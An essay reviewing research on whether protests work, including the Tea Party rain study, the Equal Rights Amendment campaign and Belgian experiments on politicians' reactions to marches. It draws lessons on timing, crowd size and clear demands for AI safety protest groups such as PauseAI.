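The campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution, had a firm deadline in 1982. *Who Stopped the Equal Rights Amendment?* (Strickland, 2025) describes the protests in Illinois, one of the states that had not yet approved it. Thousands of people protested at the state Capitol, the National Organization for Women held all-night vigils and Catholic activists went on hunger strike. On 25 June 1982 the state senate voted 31 to 27 in favour, short of the three-fifths majority required.

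Thirty states approved the Equal Rights Amendment within a year of Congress proposing it, and lobbyists mostly stayed away from states where it passed easily. Because campaigners go where they might lose, a simple comparison of states would make their efforts look useless or harmful even if they helped. Comparing AI bills would have the same problem. For example, supporters of SB 1047 hired a plane to circle Sacramento because they were worried about a veto.

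Strickland studied lobbying rather than protest. He matched 6,952 votes by state legislators with lists of registered lobbyists, and found that Republicans voted for a side more often when it had more lobbyists, but Democrats did not. He concludes that lobbying probably did not determine whether the amendment succeeded.

The Equal Rights Amendment's early success may be more useful to AI campaigners than its failure in Illinois. Most of the states that approved it did so before its opponents began to organise properly in 1973. American AI campaigners have probably missed their chance to act before opponents organise, because technology companies and investors were already fighting safety bills in 2024. Campaigners in countries with smaller AI industries may still have that chance.

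### What a bigger crowd achieves

It is usually hard to tell whether a large protest changes opinions or just shows that people already agree with it. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) addressed this by comparing counties where it rained on the day of a protest with counties where it stayed dry. The conservative Tea Party movement held rallies in 542 counties on 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns are due, and between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. Rain cut turnout by about half. Since rain has nothing to do with politics, and the comparison adjusted for each place's usual chance of rain at that time of year, any later difference between wet and dry counties probably came from the rallies.

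| Outcome | Difference where the rally day was dry |
|---|---|
| Protesters, April 2009 | About twice as many |
| Local newspaper coverage that week | About one more article per newspaper |
| Local organisers, 2010 | About 13% more |
| Protesters, April 2010 | About twice as many |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | About 6 percentage points higher |
| Republican votes for the House, November 2010 | About 7% more |
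| House members' voting records, 2010 | About one more conservative vote in 24 |

Dry weather raised the share of the population who protested by 0.082 percentage points and the share who later voted Republican by 1.04 points, which works out to roughly 12 or 13 extra votes for each extra protester. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21), but even at the lower end, protesters influenced people who had stayed at home.

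As a check, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis using rain on other days between 1980 and 2008, and none produced as large a combined effect. But rain also makes a rally less pleasant and might keep reporters away, so some of the benefit may have come from the quality of the rally rather than its size.

The results don't fit PauseAI's argument that protests work by showing officials how many voters care. Politicians could learn little about voters' views from turnout that rain had reduced, and they could find out what voters thought from other sources over the following months. If the rallies had worked mainly as a signal, their effect on politicians should have faded, but it was at least as large in 2010 as in 2009.

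Madestam and colleagues think that meeting other people mattered more. Many local Tea Party groups began with organisers who had first met at a rally or other protest. This supports the view of the participant in PauseAI US's Washington conference who thought the demonstration there had affected the protesters more than Congress. It is also a reason to leave time for people to talk after a march, as Pull the Plug did with its assembly in February 2026.

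### A trigger event followed by a fixed date

The Tea Party timed its protests around both a trigger event and a calendar date. In February 2009 a television presenter attacked the government's plan to refinance mortgages and called for a "Chicago Tea Party". A few small protests followed that month. The nationwide rallies came on 15 April, the deadline for filing federal tax returns and an obvious date for a movement against taxes. This gave organisers about two months to prepare.

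Irreplaceable took about six weeks after the September 2026 warnings to organise a walkout at 50 sites. The Tea Party took perhaps two weeks longer and held more than ten times as many rallies. It had help from national organisations, and anger about the financial crisis was already widespread, so a better date for the walkout would not have closed most of the gap. But the comparison suggests that organisers can wait a couple of months for a suitable date without losing everyone who became concerned after a trigger event.

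Although the April rallies were not timed to a particular vote in Congress, they affected how members voted that year and the next, as well as an election 19 months later. Democratic members of the House were also more likely to retire if it had not rained in their district on the day of the rallies. Campaigners who want to change votes therefore don't have to protest on the day of the vote, and protesting a year earlier may work better if it gives new local groups time to grow.

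Protests may also affect who runs for office. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Protests Can Swing Elections* (2018) describes a study of local protests and every congressional election from 1960 to 1990. The study found that liberal protests encouraged Democrats to challenge sitting members of Congress, but conservative protests did not have the same effect on Republicans. Candidates have to decide well before an election, so a rally two weeks before polling day, like the October 2026 walkout, comes too late to add candidates to the ballot. Protests in 2027 could still affect who runs for Congress in 2028.

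A movement may recruit well at a time when it has little chance of passing a law. In *Signals or Mixed Signals*, Cornwall, King and colleagues studied the formation of state suffrage organisations separately from the passage of suffrage bills, and argue that conditions that favour one do not necessarily favour the other. In September 2026, for example, PauseAI UK gained supporters faster than ever, but Britain had no government bill on frontier AI for them to influence, and the US House was about to go into recess.

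Campaigners can prepare better for trigger events if they know what frightens people. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. If so, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 was a promising moment for a protest. PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, mentioned the dispute in a speech at the London march that week, but the organisers had already planned the march around other concerns. But the finding is about public attitudes and does not show that a protest about autonomous weapons would attract more people or change more votes.

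### Do fixed dates help with the press?

The Tea Party study also offers some evidence about news pegs. Madestam and colleagues counted articles in 255 local newspapers and found that, in the week of the rallies, newspapers in rainy areas published about one fewer article on the movement, a difference equal to 20–25% of the average. Rain halved the crowds, so coverage fell proportionally much less than turnout. Reporters apparently had a reason to write about the Tea Party that week even where fewer people came.

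For most of the following year, newspapers in wet and dry areas covered the movement about equally. The gap reopened around dates that mattered to the movement, including Independence Day, the November 2009 elections and the next tax day rallies. This suggests that a strong local group gets its extra coverage mainly when reporters are already looking for a story.

A summit may not work as well as Tax Day. Tax Day gave the rallies a ready-made complaint, and they had much less competition for coverage than summit protests do, because there were no presidents giving speeches or governments announcing investments. The rallies also all took place on the same day, so the study can't show how much coverage they would have received on an ordinary weekday.

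PauseAI could test this at the Geneva summit in June 2027. If it again had groups in eighteen cities, it could randomly choose nine to protest during the summit and nine to protest a month earlier, with the same press release apart from the date. Counting local articles would show whether protesting during summit week increases or reduces local coverage, provided that the difference was large.

### How politicians judge a protest

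Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested how politicians respond to different features of a protest. In 2015 they visited 269 Belgian members of parliament, ministers and party leaders and showed each one two invented television reports about a march for better treatment of asylum seekers. The reports varied at random in the features that Charles Tilly thought gave protests their power. For example, about 500 people marched in some reports and more than 5,000 in others. The politicians then rated the importance of the issue, how far they agreed with the marchers and how likely they were to act, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

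| Change in the report | Importance | Agreement | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 marchers instead of 500 | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| One clear demand instead of several | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Peaceful march instead of broken windows and arrests | No clear effect | +0.38 | No clear effect |
| Another march planned instead of no plans | +0.18, possibly chance | No clear effect | No clear effect |

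These effects are small compared with the existing differences between politicians' views. A march with all four features in its favour raised average agreement from 5.3 to 6.4, whereas the most sympathetic kind of politician scored about 8.6 and the least sympathetic about 2.4. But the features moved politicians on the left and right by similar amounts, so campaigners would probably gain most by approaching people who are already close to acting.

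The last row of the table shows the experiment's closest test of timing. One version of the report described the march as the second in ten days, with another planned for the following week. Politicians who saw this version were more likely to say they would mention the protest to colleagues, although the effect on their overall rating of importance might have been due to chance. Organisers can apply this finding with little extra effort by announcing the date of the next protest at each march.

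The result for unity suggests that a coalition partner with separate demands has to far more than double the crowd to be worth including, at least for persuading politicians. Pull the Plug roughly doubled the size of PauseAI's February march but brought different demands. If every doubling of a crowd has the same effect, the experiment's increase from 500 to 5,000 people amounts to about 3.3 doublings, and each one would raise agreement by about 0.08 points. Losing a clear demand would lower it by up to 0.35 points. This calculation is rough because the experiment used only two crowd sizes and the reports also described the smaller crowd as disappointing.

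At the February march, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI said it was time to listen when so many different people all said to slow down. Wouters and Walgrave also varied the diversity of the crowd in their fictional march and found that it made no significant difference. A mixed crowd is therefore fine if everyone agrees on the demand. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of how protest affects attention in Congress, also concludes that protests with a focused message are more likely to influence policy.

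The size of a protest may matter less in local politics than campaigners expect. In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) described invented protests to 1,003 local politicians, varying how large and peaceful they were and how easily politicians could act on the demand. Politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests, while the effect of size was mostly limited to a party's agenda. PauseAI can easily keep its protests peaceful, and has done so.

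Politicians may also consider how much protesters sacrifice to take part. In research described by Inkstick, political scientist LaGina Gause argues that legislators should take more notice when people with little money or time march, because marching demands more of them. She found support for this in congressional votes on civil rights in the early 1990s. Many AI safety campaigners work in technology, academia or policy, so politicians may be less impressed when they give up a Saturday. Employees of AI companies are also well paid, but those who protest publicly may be risking their careers, so even a few of them could be persuasive.

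### What carries over to crowds of 20 to 1,000

The evidence for acting early probably applies best to AI safety protests, because it depends on how legislatures work rather than on how many people march. Small groups have even more reason to avoid the late stages, since they have fewer volunteers to spare. But an early protest may still go unnoticed if it is small. Suffragists were part of a movement that legislators could hardly ignore, whereas a minister may not hear about 20 people who spend an hour outside the ministry.

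The benefits of bringing people together should also carry over, at least partly. The average Tea Party rally in the study had 815 people, which is no bigger than London's November 2026 march if the higher estimates are right. Small crowds may make it easier to meet people. However, this will produce new groups only if newcomers come. If Krueger is right that nearly everyone at the first San Francisco march already knew someone going, it may have created fewer new connections than a Tea Party rally of the same size.

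The effect on elections carries over much less well to AI safety protests. The Tea Party brought out about 0.16% of the population across the counties studied, which in London would be around 14,500 people. Even if each of 1,000 marchers in London produced 12 votes, those 12,000 votes would be spread over 75 parliamentary constituencies, or 160 in each, and few seats are that close. Tea Party supporters also had a major party to vote for, while people who want a pause in AI development have no obvious equivalent in Britain or the United States.

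The Belgian experiment can't be used to predict how politicians would react to 20 protesters, because its smallest march had 500 people, more than nearly every AI safety protest so far. The politicians also had to watch a television news report about the march, whereas most small protests never appear on television. Going from 20 people to 500 might matter a great deal because it gets a protest onto the news, or not at all because politicians consider both crowds negligible.

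AI campaigners may have an advantage because their issue is newer. Wouters and Walgrave chose asylum, an issue on which most politicians had firm opinions, and expected protests about newer issues to have more influence. Many legislators have probably thought much less about frontier AI than about immigration. This advantage will shrink as parties settle on their positions, which is another reason to reach legislators early.

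Little of this research applies to protests at company offices. Politicians respond to crowds partly because they want to be re-elected, but chief executives don't stand for election. A march past OpenAI could still recruit organisers and donors, as the Tea Party rallies did, even if the company ignored it. Studies of legislators' votes don't show whether a march would change the company's plans.

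The choice of movements also makes protest look more effective than it usually is. Researchers tend to study suffrage, civil rights, the anti-Vietnam War movement and the Tea Party because these movements were large and important. Researchers have much less reason to study a group that held a few 20-person protests and then gave up. Even an accurate estimate of what the Tea Party achieved would therefore be too optimistic for a typical small campaign.
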